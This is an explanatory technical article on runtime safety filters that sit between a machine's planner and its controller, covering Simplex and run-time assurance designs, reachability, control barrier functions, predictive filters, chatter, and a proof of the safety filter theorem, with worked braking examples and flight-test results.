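# Runtime safety filters between planner and controller: what they guarantee, where they fail, and how live sensor data change their decisions

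## What is a runtime safety filter, and where does it sit?

A runtime safety filter is a component of a robot, vehicle or aircraft that checks the planner's proposals while the machine is running and passes, modifies or replaces each one before it takes effect. The planner chooses what the machine should do next, the controller turns that choice into motor, brake or steering signals, and the filter sits between the two. Control theorists, computer scientists and aerospace engineers contributed to the idea under names such as run-time assurance, the Simplex architecture and shielding. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) attribute some reinvention of existing ideas to these differences in terminology.

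### One motion from sensor to motor

Suppose a drone is flying down a street towards a wall. Its sensors measure a distance of 10 metres to the wall and a speed of 8 metres per second. The planner is set to reach a waypoint near the wall quickly, so it outputs a command to hold that speed for another half-second. Without a filter, the controller would convert the command into rotor speeds and the drone would continue at that speed.

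A filter first works out what the proposal would lead to. This drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared at most, so from 8 metres per second it needs 8 metres to stop. Half a second at constant speed would use up 4 of the 10 metres and leave 6, which is 2 too few. The filter therefore rejects the proposal. It may order full braking at once, and the drone then halts 2 metres short of the wall. Or it may alter the proposal only as far as necessary: if the drone slows at 2 metres per second squared for that half-second, it will be moving at 7 metres per second with 6.25 metres left, and a stop from that speed takes a little over 6.1. In both cases the controller receives the filter's command in place of the planner's, and the cycle starts again with fresh sensor readings. (The sum ignores wind, computing delay and measurement error, all of which a real filter has to allow for.)

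The example contains the three parts that Hsu and colleagues find in every such filter. The monitor judges whether a proposed output is safe, here by comparing stopping distance with remaining distance. The intervention is what the filter does to an output that fails this test. The fallback is a simple action or policy, here full braking, that the filter can use when it rejects the planner's output. The monitor also depends on the fallback, because it checks whether the fallback would still work after the proposed motion. A drone that slows gently in time may never brake hard, but the filter keeps that option available from one cycle to the next.

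Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a filter which can only switch between planner and fallback may do so rapidly near the limit. That wears out actuators, and a car that intervened only by braking at full force would be unpleasant to ride in. Filters that modify the command smoothly avoid this rapid switching but take more computation. A switching filter also needs a rule for returning control to the planner. Some filters return it as soon as the danger condition lapses, while others keep the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met, which may be as strict as a human operator's approval.

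### Why "not yet crashed" is not "safe"

Engineers use the term failure set for the states that must never occur, such as a drone in contact with a wall, a car off the highway, or a robotic prosthesis that forces its user's joint past its range of motion. A safe set is a set of states from which the machine can still avoid failure for all future time, so it is narrower than everything outside the failure set. The drone that has 6 metres left at 8 metres per second is in neither set, because it has not hit anything but no command its rotors can carry out will prevent the collision. Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. A monitor that compared the machine's state only with the failure set would react too late to prevent failure.

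The boundary of the safe set depends on the machine as well as its surroundings. With brakes half as strong, the drone would need 16 metres to stop from the same speed, and it would already have been unable to stop in time when the planner made its proposal. The boundary also depends on the fallback. A ground vehicle can usually stop and remain safely at rest indefinitely. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its designers look for a motion it can safely repeat indefinitely, such as a holding circle. Hobbs and colleagues describe safe orbits that serve the same purpose for spacecraft. If the fallback brings the machine into such a state within a few seconds, checking those seconds can be enough to guarantee safety for all later time.

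It is easy to find a safe set but much harder to find a useful one. A robot that never moves avoids collisions in a static room, but Hsu and colleagues remark that customers may return it because it does nothing. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge onto a moderately busy highway. A designer would like the largest possible safe set, which contains every state from which an escape exists, because a filter built on it would interfere only with commands that would eliminate the last escape.

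### Three levels of filtering

Planning happens in stages, and a filter can follow any of them. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes the software of a surveillance drone that patrols a city. An application layer picks the next place to visit, a motion planner computes waypoints to get there, and a library of motion routines produces the low-level commands that take the drone from each waypoint to the next. Each stage is a planner for the stage below it, so there are several positions "between planner and controller". Three levels cover most designs: lists of named actions, trajectories, and velocity or force commands.

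A list of named actions might be "go to the kitchen, fill the kettle, bring it to the table". A filter at this level has access to the order of the steps, the places and objects they mention, and resources such as battery charge, so it can block a sequence that would be dangerous at any speed. It has no access to the motion itself, so it cannot check how fast the robot will go to the kitchen or whether its arm will clear the door frame. This gap matters more now that language models write such lists. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots that run on learned models, note that an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to a hazardous movement, and that guardrails on text do not verify whether an action respects the limits of the hardware or the room.

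A filter at the trajectory level receives a planned path through space, often with timing, and can check it against a map to find where it crosses a wall. It cannot determine from the path alone how closely the machine will follow it. Desai and colleagues sent a drone repeatedly through four waypoints using the low-level controllers of PX4, a widely available autopilot. Those controllers optimise for time, and in fast manoeuvres the drone overshot and its actual trajectories ran into obstacles. A filter that had approved the straight lines between the waypoints could not have detected this.

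Velocity and force commands are the last stage before the motors. A filter here works with the machine's actual speed and the real limits of its actuators, and it catches dangerous commands regardless of which earlier stage produced them. However, a velocity for the next fraction of a second contains no information about its purpose. The filter can keep an arm from striking a person, but it cannot determine from the command whether the arm is carrying a cup of water or a cup of bleach, or whether the planner has chosen a destination from which the robot lacks the battery to return.

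Larger systems put filters at several levels because no level covers the others. Desai and colleagues split the drone's requirement to avoid obstacles into two parts: the planned path must be free of collisions, and the drone must stay close to that path. A separate guarded module enforces each part, and a third makes the drone land before its battery runs out. The proof that these modules together keep the drone safe assumes a simplified city where every obstacle is static and known in advance, there is no wind, and the software that estimates the drone's position is accurate within bounds.

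Filtering each module independently is not enough, because one filter's guarantee can depend on how another module behaves. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, shows this with a small ground rover that must never run out of power. When the rover's charge falls below a threshold, a filter on its mission planner sends it back to the last charging station it visited. The threshold is correct only if the return trip uses no more energy than the outbound trip did. A simple, certified navigation controller guarantees this, but the rover's ordinary navigation software does not. Navigation therefore has to switch to the certified controller at the same time as the mission-level filter steps in. Otherwise, the rover may run out of power on the way back even if both filters work as designed.

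### Why engineers separate safety from performance

Designers usually add a runtime filter because nobody can prove that a capable planner is safe. According to Desai and colleagues, a modern planner combines third-party libraries, search routines and neural networks, which run concurrently and exchange messages in an order that varies from run to run. Exhaustive testing is impractical, and proof methods have not kept up with the complexity. Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation demands stringent evidence about any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours, and there is no obvious way to supply it for a learned planner.

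A filter only has to establish that a fallback remains available. It does not have to find a good route, save fuel or please a passenger. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying the filter therefore takes no more work as the planner becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they replace the planner with a new version. The second advantage may matter more to a company that retrains its planner every few weeks.

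A perfect filter overrides only those commands that would take the machine out of the largest safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that with such a filter, designers could ignore safety entirely when they build the planner, and the machine could still reach the best performance that safety allows. But nobody can compute a perfect filter for most robots of practical interest. The standard numerical method becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and a drone that moves and turns in three dimensions is usually described with twelve. Working filters use smaller safe sets, so they block some harmless commands and separate safety from performance only approximately.

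The whole burden of proving safety shifts from the planner to the filter. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about an aviation standard for such filters, explains that the guarding components must meet the assurance level that the guarded function would have needed. The fallback may fly less well than the planner, but it has to work safely everywhere the planner operates. Where designers have no monitor that can detect misbehaviour, or no fallback that can correct it, they must develop one or forbid the machine to operate there. Hobbs and colleagues add that designers still need some confidence in the planner that the filter guards.

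### The Simplex architecture and its descendants

Engineers first developed the best-known ancestor of these designs to safely upgrade feedback control and radar systems while they were running. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted industrial plants, too, to be able to upgrade their control software without stopping. They describe a line manager who refused a process improvement that a research department had demonstrated on a pilot plant, because the last attempt to change the code had brought production down and cost thousands of dollars. The standard protection at the time was to run identical software on several computers and take a majority vote, which guards against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the program. Voting also hinders upgrades, because the vote cancels any improvement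 made to only a minority of the computers, while upgrading the majority lets any new bug take control.

Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, lets the computers run different programs. A trusted, simple controller stands ready while an untrusted, more capable one runs the plant, and a switch hands control to the simple one if the plant comes too close to damage. Sha and colleagues sorted the plant's states into operational states, "mishap" states in which damage or injury occurs, and hazardous states in between that serve as the safety margin. They demonstrated the system on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a computer keeps balancing it, and invited members of the audience to insert bugs into the control program as it ran. By their account the bugs could not make the balancing worse. A pendulum is a forgiving test, since its dynamics are simple and well known, but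 an audience inserting errors of its own choice is a better trial than a list of faults drawn up by the designers. (Nagarajan and colleagues date the term "simplex architecture" to a 1998 paper by Seto and others; the 1995 report already uses it.)

A runtime safety filter follows the principle of "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this principle with sorting. A programmer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast program runs first and is restricted to rearranging the items, so it cannot add, delete or change any. A verified routine then checks in one pass whether the result is in order. If the answer is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting, so the output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

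Unlike the result of a sort, a steering command for a moving machine often can't be checked for correctness. Sha uses an easier check, which is whether the command would leave the machine in a state from which the simple controller can still keep it stable. A command that might fail this check is blocked, and any other goes through, even though it may not be the correct one. He cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex, and whose secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. The untrusted part can also be a person, as in Sha's example of a pump that lets surgical patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button and has to be safe whatever the patient does.

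Aviation adopted the scheme under the name run-time assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues credit a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory with applying the term, and a 2015 study with extending the scheme to several layers of flight software at once. The standards body ASTM International then published its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) for unmanned aircraft. According to NASA slides, the agency's research on small drones prompted the working group after the US aviation regulator heard of it. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time. It allows manufacturers to use a function they cannot certify by traditional means, even one built from automotive parts or from components whose source code is unavailable,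 as long as certified components bound its behaviour.

Each community kept its own words for the same parts, and "controller" in the Simplex papers often means what roboticists would call a planner.

| Part | Phan and colleagues (Simplex) | Hobbs and colleagues | Nagarajan and colleagues (ASTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded planner | advanced controller | primary controller | complex function |
| Monitor | decision module | boundary monitor | safety monitor |
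| Intervention | decision module | decision logic | switch |
| Fallback | baseline controller | backup controller | recovery function |

### Alarms and safety training

An alarm monitors a system but cannot intervene, so it works only if someone responds. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a cockpit voice called out the altitude and then told him to pull up, while his instructor shouted over the radio three times, but he could not respond. The aircraft survived because it also had an automatic ground-collision system, a full safety filter that could intervene as well as monitor, which rolled the wings level and pulled up.

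Safety training changes the planner itself. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between changing the objective so that the learner avoids risk and leaving the objective alone but putting a filter around the learner. Changing the objective makes dangerous proposals rarer, but it doesn't check each proposal before the machine acts on it. The same is true of training language models to refuse harmful requests, so Feng and colleagues want runtime checks and hardware safeguards as well. A filter doesn't improve the planner's proposals, and if the planner keeps pushing against the limit, the machine will move jerkily and inefficiently. Hsu and colleagues report that Akametalu and others combined the two approaches by including the filter's measure of safety in the reward from which the planner learned, and the filter then had to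 intervene less often.

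## How does a filter decide whether to pass a motion command?

Before a filter passes a motion command, its monitor must check whether the machine could still avoid failure afterwards. Engineers do this in three main ways. They can calculate the answer for every state in advance (Hamilton-Jacobi reachability), write a formula that limits how fast the machine may use up its safety margin (control barrier functions), or simulate an escape in every control cycle (predictive filters).

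The same example works for all three. A vehicle drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at up to 4 metres per second squared, and its filter makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b the braking limit, so the vehicle needs 12.5 metres to stop. The planner commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared in two cases, one with the obstacle 20 metres away and the other with it 14 metres away. The distance and speed readings are exact, and the brakes respond immediately.

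### The safety value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability assigns every state x a safety value V(x), calculated from a margin function g(x) that measures how far the state is from the failure set. For the vehicle, this margin is the distance d to the obstacle. V(x) is the smallest margin from x onwards if the machine uses the best possible commands. Failure is unavoidable where V is negative. The states where V is zero or more make up the largest possible safe set.

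For the vehicle, the best command is full braking, and the smallest margin is the gap left once the vehicle has stopped, so V = d − v²/(2b). V is 7.5 metres when the obstacle is 20 metres away and 1.5 metres when it is 14 metres away.

Most machines have no such formula, and a computer has to build V by working backwards in time. Hsu and colleagues give a rule that the computer applies again and again to every state:

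V_new(x) = min { g(x), max over u of min over w of V_old(f(x, u, w)) }

Here f is the model that predicts the next state from the current state x, the command u and a disturbance w such as wind. Before the first pass, V_old equals g. In each pass the computer tries every command, assumes the worst disturbance for each, and keeps the best result. It then takes the smaller of that result and the present margin, because a later escape can't undo an earlier collision. For the vehicle at 14 metres, with no disturbance, the first pass lowers the value from 14 to 13.02 metres, which is the distance left after 0.1 seconds of full braking. The next pass lowers it to 12.08 metres. The value settles at 1.5 metres after 25 passes, because each pass covers 0.1 seconds and the vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to stop.

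The alternation of max and min comes from the theory of pursuit games, which Rufus Isaacs developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s. Isaacs replaced the yes-or-no outcome of a pursuit, capture or escape, with a number, the smallest distance reached between pursuer and evader. He showed that the best strategies for this number are also best for achieving capture or escape. In a safety calculation, the machine is the evader and the disturbance is the pursuer, chosen to force the machine into the failure set if possible.

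The filter predicts the state that the planner's command would lead to under the worst disturbance, and passes the command if V is still at least zero there. Otherwise it applies the command that keeps V as high as possible. With 20 metres to the obstacle, a tenth of a second of acceleration would leave the vehicle 18.99 metres away at 10.2 metres per second, where V is 5.985 metres, so the command passes. With 14 metres, the same acceleration would bring V to −0.015 metres, and the vehicle would then hit the obstacle however hard it braked, so the filter brakes immediately. Under the given model, no safe filter is less restrictive.

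V has to be computed in advance, which becomes impractical for systems with more than about six state variables. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, in *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, computed V for a pendulum with two state variables, angle and angular velocity, on a grid of 101 by 201 points, which took about a minute on a standard laptop. But each added variable multiplies the number of grid points. At 100 points per variable, two variables need ten thousand points and six need a trillion. Researchers have tried to handle larger systems by splitting them into smaller parts or by training neural networks to approximate V, but Hsu and colleagues caution that a filter built on a learned value function has no guarantee of its own. Even an ordinary grid introduces some numerical error, so Wabersich and colleagues required V to be at least 0.02 in the pendulum example.

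### The control barrier function

A control barrier function h is also non-negative on a safe set, but the set need not be the largest one. The function also limits how fast the machine may approach the edge of the set. A command u is acceptable if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a decay rate. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of α·h.) Far from the edge h is large, so the margin may shrink quickly. Close to the edge it may shrink only slowly, and at the edge it may not shrink at all. The decay rate matters a great deal in practice. With α equal to zero the vehicle could never give up any margin, and it would have to brake at full force even with a kilometre of clear road ahead.

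For many machines ḣ depends linearly on the command. The filter can then find the acceptable command closest to the planner's by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably:

minimise ½‖u − u_plan‖², subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x) and the actuator limits

For the vehicle, take h = d − v²/(2b) and a decay rate of 5 per second. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate a, the acceleration, so ḣ = −v(1 + a/b). Putting this into the condition gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

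a ≤ b(5h/v − 1)

With 20 metres to the obstacle, h is 7.5 and the limit is 11 metres per second squared, so the filter leaves the requested acceleration of 2 unchanged. With 14 metres, h is 1.5 and the limit is −1, so the vehicle must brake at 1 metre per second squared. Because there is only one command here, the quadratic program just picks the smaller of the request and the limit.

The filter is easy to run once it has a suitable h, but finding one can be hard. An obvious candidate for a car is h = d − Tv, which requires a gap that grows with speed, where T is a time in seconds. *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) describes this form for adaptive cruise control. If T is one second and the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 11 metres away, h is 1. The vehicle therefore counts as safe, although it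 needs 12.5 metres to stop. With the same decay rate, the filter would require braking at 5 metres per second squared, but the vehicle can brake at only 4, so the quadratic program would have no solution. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) describes the same kind of conflict for a cruise controller that must keep a fixed minimum distance.

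Including the stopping distance in h removes the conflict, because full braking then keeps h constant. A constant h satisfies the condition wherever h is non-negative, so the program always has a solution. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) addresses a harder version of the cruise-control problem, in which the car ahead changes speed and the following car has limited force available.

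There is no comparable general recipe for a machine with many joints or complicated dynamics. Designers work with simplified models, search among polynomials by numerical optimisation, or learn h from data. Wabersich and colleagues call the search for barrier functions under actuator limits an open research question. One known source is the safety value function V, which Hsu and colleagues note is itself a valid barrier function where it is smooth enough. In the braking example, h and V are the same formula.

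### The predictive filter

A predictive filter needs a fallback and a terminal set, but no formula for the safe set. The terminal set is a small set of states, such as standing still, where the machine can certainly remain safe. In each cycle the filter simulates the planner's command up to the next decision and then simulates the fallback. If the simulated machine reaches the terminal set without entering the failure set, the command passes. Otherwise the fallback takes over, and it is sure to work in the model because the filter checked it in an earlier cycle. Hsu and colleagues call this scheme model predictive shielding.

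During 0.1 seconds at the requested acceleration, the vehicle would cover 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second. It would then need 10.2²/8 = 13.005 metres to stop. The filter accepts the command from 20 metres away, because 18.99 metres would remain, but rejects it from 14 metres away, because only 12.99 would remain. At 14 metres, it would still accept a command to hold constant speed, because the vehicle would have 13 metres left and need 12.5 to stop.

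These decisions match the value function's because full braking is the best possible escape here. A gentler fallback would make them differ. A fallback that braked at 3 metres per second squared would need 17.34 metres to stop from 10.2 metres per second, so the filter would reject the same request at 18 metres. The simulation also has to run long enough for the vehicle to stop. If it covered only two seconds of full braking, the filter could not approve any speed above 8 metres per second, even on an empty road.

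A single simulated path is enough only if the model is exact. Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, built a filter for a spacecraft that must keep one axis pointing within a permitted angle while unknown but limited torques disturb it. The filter:

1. reads the current state, the desired command and the fallback's control law;
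2. computes a box that contains every state the spacecraft could reach under the desired command, whatever the disturbance does within its bound;
3. computes a sequence of further boxes for the fallback, starting from all the states in that box;
4. passes the command if every box in the sequence respects the angle limit and the last one lies inside the terminal set, and otherwise applies the fallback.

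The boxes are deliberately a little larger than necessary, so the filter may reject a safe command, but it will not pass a dangerous one as long as disturbances stay within the bound. Abate and colleagues tested the filter on a spacecraft simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology while a person gave potentially unsafe commands with a joystick. The platform updated its commands about ten times a second, and the filter took about a millisecond to compute each update.

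Other predictive filters search for an escape instead of relying on a fixed one. The version that Wabersich and colleagues describe plans N commands ahead in every cycle:

minimise ‖u_plan − u₀‖, such that the commands u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} respect the actuator limits, keep the machine out of the failure set and bring it into the terminal set

The machine carries out only u₀, and the filter then solves the problem again. The machine never has to follow a planned escape to the end as long as an escape continues to exist. If the filter found an escape in the last cycle, the rest of it is still available, so if the model is exact, the problem still has a solution. This method can give a larger safe set than a fixed fallback, but the filter has to solve a demanding optimisation problem in real time. An unexpected disturbance can also push the machine into a state from which no solution exists. To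 handle this, designers let the optimisation violate its limits at a heavy penalty, so that the filter still returns a command, although the machine may not get back to the safe set.

### Permissiveness and smoothness

In the braking example, all three filters use the same safe set, d ≥ v²/(2b), but their decisions differ when the vehicle is at 14 metres. The predictive filter would let the vehicle continue at constant speed, because it checks only whether the vehicle will still be inside the safe set at the next decision. The barrier filter already makes the vehicle brake, because it also limits how much of the remaining margin the vehicle may use up before then.

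The table shows the acceleration, in metres per second squared, that each design would pass on if the vehicle were moving at 10 metres per second and the planner requested +2. The middle column shows the output of a predictive filter, which searches for the smallest change to the request that passes its test.

| Distance to obstacle | Predictive filter, switches to full braking | Predictive filter, smallest change | Barrier filter, decay rate 5 per second |
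|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 15 m | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| 14 m | −4 | +1.9 | −1 |
| 13 m | −4 | −2.0 | −3 |
| 12.5 m | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The barrier filter begins to reduce the requested acceleration at 15.5 metres and moves from acceleration to full braking over 3 metres. The predictive filter that makes the smallest change to the request passes it unchanged until about 14 metres, then moves to full braking over 1.5 metres, so it is more permissive but less smooth than the barrier filter. The switching filter, also predictive, is equally permissive until it intervenes, but then the commanded acceleration goes from +2 to −4 in a single step.

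A designer can make the barrier filter more permissive by raising the decay rate, or smoother by lowering it. At 1 per second, the filter would require braking at 1 metre per second squared even with 20 metres to the obstacle. At 10 per second, it would allow the full acceleration of 2 metres per second squared at 14 metres, which is slightly too much. The barrier condition covers only the instant when the filter checks it, but the vehicle holds the command for a tenth of a second. By the end of that time, the remaining distance would be 1.5 centimetres less than the vehicle needs to stop. Hsu and colleagues require the decay rate to stay below one divided by the cycle time, which is 10 per second here, and add that practical filters usually include a small extra margin for the error that builds up between cycles.

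### Switching, minimal modification and chatter

The choice between switching and minimal modification is separate from the choice of safe set. Hobbs and colleagues compared four filters on a simple system with a position, a velocity and a limited acceleration, much like the vehicle. Two filters used a safe set computed in advance, and two found theirs by simulation. In each pair, one filter switched and the other solved a quadratic program. They concluded that the type of intervention has the greatest effect on how the machine behaves, while the source of the safe set has the greatest effect on what the designer has to supply.

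Near the edge of the safe set, a switching filter can alternate rapidly between the planner and the fallback, which engineers call chatter. Suppose the vehicle is 14 metres from the obstacle and its planner keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The switching filter rejects the command and brakes fully for one cycle. The vehicle is now 13.02 metres away and moving at 9.6 metres per second, so accelerating for another tenth of a second passes the test with 4.5 centimetres to spare, and the filter allows it. In the next cycle the command fails again, and the vehicle brakes fully until it has almost stopped. A passenger would feel hard braking, a short push forwards and hard braking again. Starting from the same point, the barrier filter would increase its braking gradually, from 1.0 to 2.5, 3.2 and then 3.6 metres per second squared.

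The vehicle accelerates only once because full braking preserves its margin without adding to it. Many fallbacks move the machine back into the interior of the safe set, so the filter can keep alternating between the planner's command and the fallback for as long as the planner commands motion toward the boundary. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes this cycle and warns that, besides causing discomfort and wear, it may invalidate the error bounds the filter relies on. Engineers usually fit the filter's model to data from ordinary operation, and rapidly alternating commands may make the machine respond in ways those data don't cover. The paper proposes looking further ahead when choosing the correction.

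Another remedy is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time after each intervention. Some minimum is necessary even in theory, because an ideal switch could otherwise change over infinitely often in a finite time. But Wabersich and colleagues note that a short minimum still permits chatter, and a long one can leave the planner with little control.

Minimal modification avoids most chatter but still allows some abrupt changes. The barrier filter in the example follows the planner exactly down to 15.5 metres and then starts to reduce the command, so a graph of the acceleration has a corner there. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) treats such corners as a defect of quadratic-program filters and replaces the quadratic program with a formula that moves smoothly between the planner's command and a safe one.

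### One pendulum under every filter

Wabersich and colleagues simulated the main designs on the same upright pendulum. Its angle had to stay within 0.3 radians of vertical and its angular velocity within 0.6 radians per second, and its motor could produce at most 3 newton-metres of torque. Gravity exerts almost 6 newton-metres at 0.3 radians, so the motor cannot recover a pendulum at rest beyond about half the permitted angle. For the first six seconds, the desired command was full torque in one direction, then the other, then the first again, chosen to break the limits. An ordinary stabilising controller then took over.

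Every filter kept the pendulum within its limits. A basic switching filter chattered badly and had a small safe set, which was derived from a simplified linear model. The filter based on the value function had a much larger safe set and intervened less often, so it chattered less. The barrier filter removed the chatter but had a smaller safe set than the value-function filter. A predictive filter with a 20-step horizon changed the commands least overall but needed several orders of magnitude more computation. The same predictive filter performed worst when its horizon was only two steps.

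Wabersich and colleagues also calculated what a filter could achieve if it had all the desired commands in advance. This ideal filter overrode the commands for less than two seconds at the start, moving the pendulum to a position where it could follow them unchanged for the rest of the run. It did far better than any of the real filters, which differed little from one another by comparison. The ranking of the real filters comes from one simulated system with an exactly known model. The barrier filter's safe set was a simple ellipse chosen by hand, and a better barrier function could well have changed that filter's rank. The large gap between the real filters and the ideal one is harder to attribute to such choices, because a real filter rarely has the planner's commands in advance.

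### Barrier functions built from a simulated escape

These methods can also be combined. In *Applied Safety Critical Control*, Gurriet (2020) argues that safe sets computed in advance do not scale to complex machines, while solving a full planning problem in every cycle takes too much computation. As a compromise, he chooses a fallback, simulates it for a limited time and uses the result as a barrier function. He applied the approach to a Segway, an industrial robot arm, a quadrotor and a lower-body exoskeleton.

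The resulting function is the smaller of the lowest safety margin along the simulated fallback and a measure of how far inside the terminal set the machine ends up. If both are non-negative, the fallback works. For the vehicle, the margin along the path is again the gap that would remain after full braking, 1.5 metres in the closer case. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares this barrier method with model predictive shielding and a related scheme, gatekeeper. All three start from the set of states from which the fallback works. The barrier method uses that set to limit each command, while the other two check whole candidate paths made up of the planner's motion followed by the fallback.

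A weak fallback still makes the safe set small. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a way to enlarge it with a second control law. This law may be good at bringing the machine back from far away but unable to keep it in the terminal set. A smooth switching function therefore switches to the original fallback near the terminal set, so the machine can return from farther away and still remain safe afterwards.

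### Blending commands smoothly

A quadratic program needs to know how the barrier function changes when the state changes. If the function comes from a simulation, the computer has to work out how the whole simulated escape would shift, and this becomes expensive for machines with many state variables. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid the calculation by mixing the desired command with the fallback:

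u = (1 − λ)·u_plan + λ·u_fallback, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and λ is 1, so the fallback has full control. Far inside the set, λ is close to zero and the planner's command passes almost unchanged. The constant β determines how close to the edge control shifts from the planner to the fallback.

Suppose β is 0.5 per metre in the braking example. With 20 metres to the obstacle, λ is about 0.02 and the blended acceleration is 1.86 instead of 2. With 14 metres, λ is 0.47 and the vehicle brakes at 0.83, close to the barrier filter's 1. But blending can change a command more than safety requires. If the planner had asked to brake at 2 metres per second squared at 14 metres, the barrier filter would have left the command unchanged, but the blended filter would still have mixed in the fallback and braked at 2.9. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*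 (2025) makes a similar criticism and shows a blended filter oscillating at the edge of the safe set. It proposes an explicit formula for the barrier filter instead, which avoids the oscillation and doesn't require running an optimiser. Blending can also work with a safe set computed in advance, as in *Robust Safety Filter Synthesis for Quaternion Attitude Dynamics* (2025), where the fallback's share increases as the state approaches the surface of an ellipsoid of safe states.

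Singletary and colleagues flew their filter in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with a human pilot in the planner's role. Their simplified model has eight state variables, too many for a grid. The fallback was a level turn through 180 degrees. In one test, the filter had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly past both limits. The aircraft stayed within them, and λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control.

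However, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down near the limits while the pilot was pushing against them. As λ rose, the fallback moved the aircraft away from the limit. λ then fell, and the pilot pushed the aircraft back. A steeper blending function or a more forceful fallback would have damped the motion, but the engineers kept the gentler settings to leave the pilot more control. The filter also began to act rather far above the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, although the measured g-load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter limited g-load only by capping the command. The developers ran the tests themselves, and Singletary heads a company that commercialises this kind of filter.

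## What does a formal safety guarantee promise?

The 14 test points on the X-62 provide evidence about only 14 manoeuvres, whereas a formal guarantee covers every command a planner could issue, including those nobody thought to test. However, the guarantee applies to a mathematical model and holds only under stated premises. According to Hsu and colleagues, a guarantee specifies a class of failures and the conditions under which a particular machine will not fail in those ways. This is their answer to the common objection that guarantees aim at "absolute safety" and so set an impossible standard. Developers of self-driving cars call such a set of conditions an operational design domain, which may include the terrain, the time of day and the types of road on which the car has to work.

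### The safety filter theorem

Hsu and colleagues derive the guarantees of value functions, barrier functions and predictive filters from a single theorem. Under this theorem, the machine stays safe for all time, whatever the planner proposes, if the fallback can keep it safe starting from its current state and the filter passes only commands after which the fallback can still do so.

To put this in symbols, let x be the state, u a command and w a disturbance, and let the model f predict the next state. W is the disturbance bound, F the failure set and π(x) the fallback's command in state x. S is the set of states from which the fallback avoids F for all future time, against every sequence of disturbances in W. The monitor computes a number m(x, u) and accepts the command if this number is zero or more. It must satisfy

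m(x, u) ≥ 0 ⟹ x ∉ F and f(x, u, w) ∈ S for every w in W

The command that the filter sends on, φ(x, u), must satisfy

m(x, π(x)) ≥ 0 ⟹ m(x, φ(x, u)) ≥ 0 for every u

Whenever the fallback would pass the monitor, the filter's output must pass it too. The theorem is that if m(x₀, π(x₀)) ≥ 0 at the start, then x_k ∉ F at every step k, for every planner and every sequence of disturbances in W.

The proof shows by induction that the machine never leaves S:

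1. At the start, the monitor accepts the fallback's command. The machine is therefore outside F now, and one step of the fallback would take it into S. That means the fallback can keep it safe for all time, so x₀ is in S.
2. Suppose the machine is in S at step k. If the filter sends on a command that the monitor accepted, the next state is in S by the condition on the monitor. If the filter applies the fallback, the next state is also in S, because a fallback that works for all time from one state also works from wherever its own command leads.
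3. Every later state is therefore in S, and no state in S belongs to F.

The second step relies on a rule that the two published conditions do not quite include. A strict monitor may reject even a fallback that would work, and read literally, the conditions then do not limit what the filter sends on. The proof holds if the filter applies the fallback anyway, as switching filters do. A filter that solves an optimisation problem needs a similar rule for cycles in which it finds no solution, and it can reuse the escape from the last cycle that had a solution.

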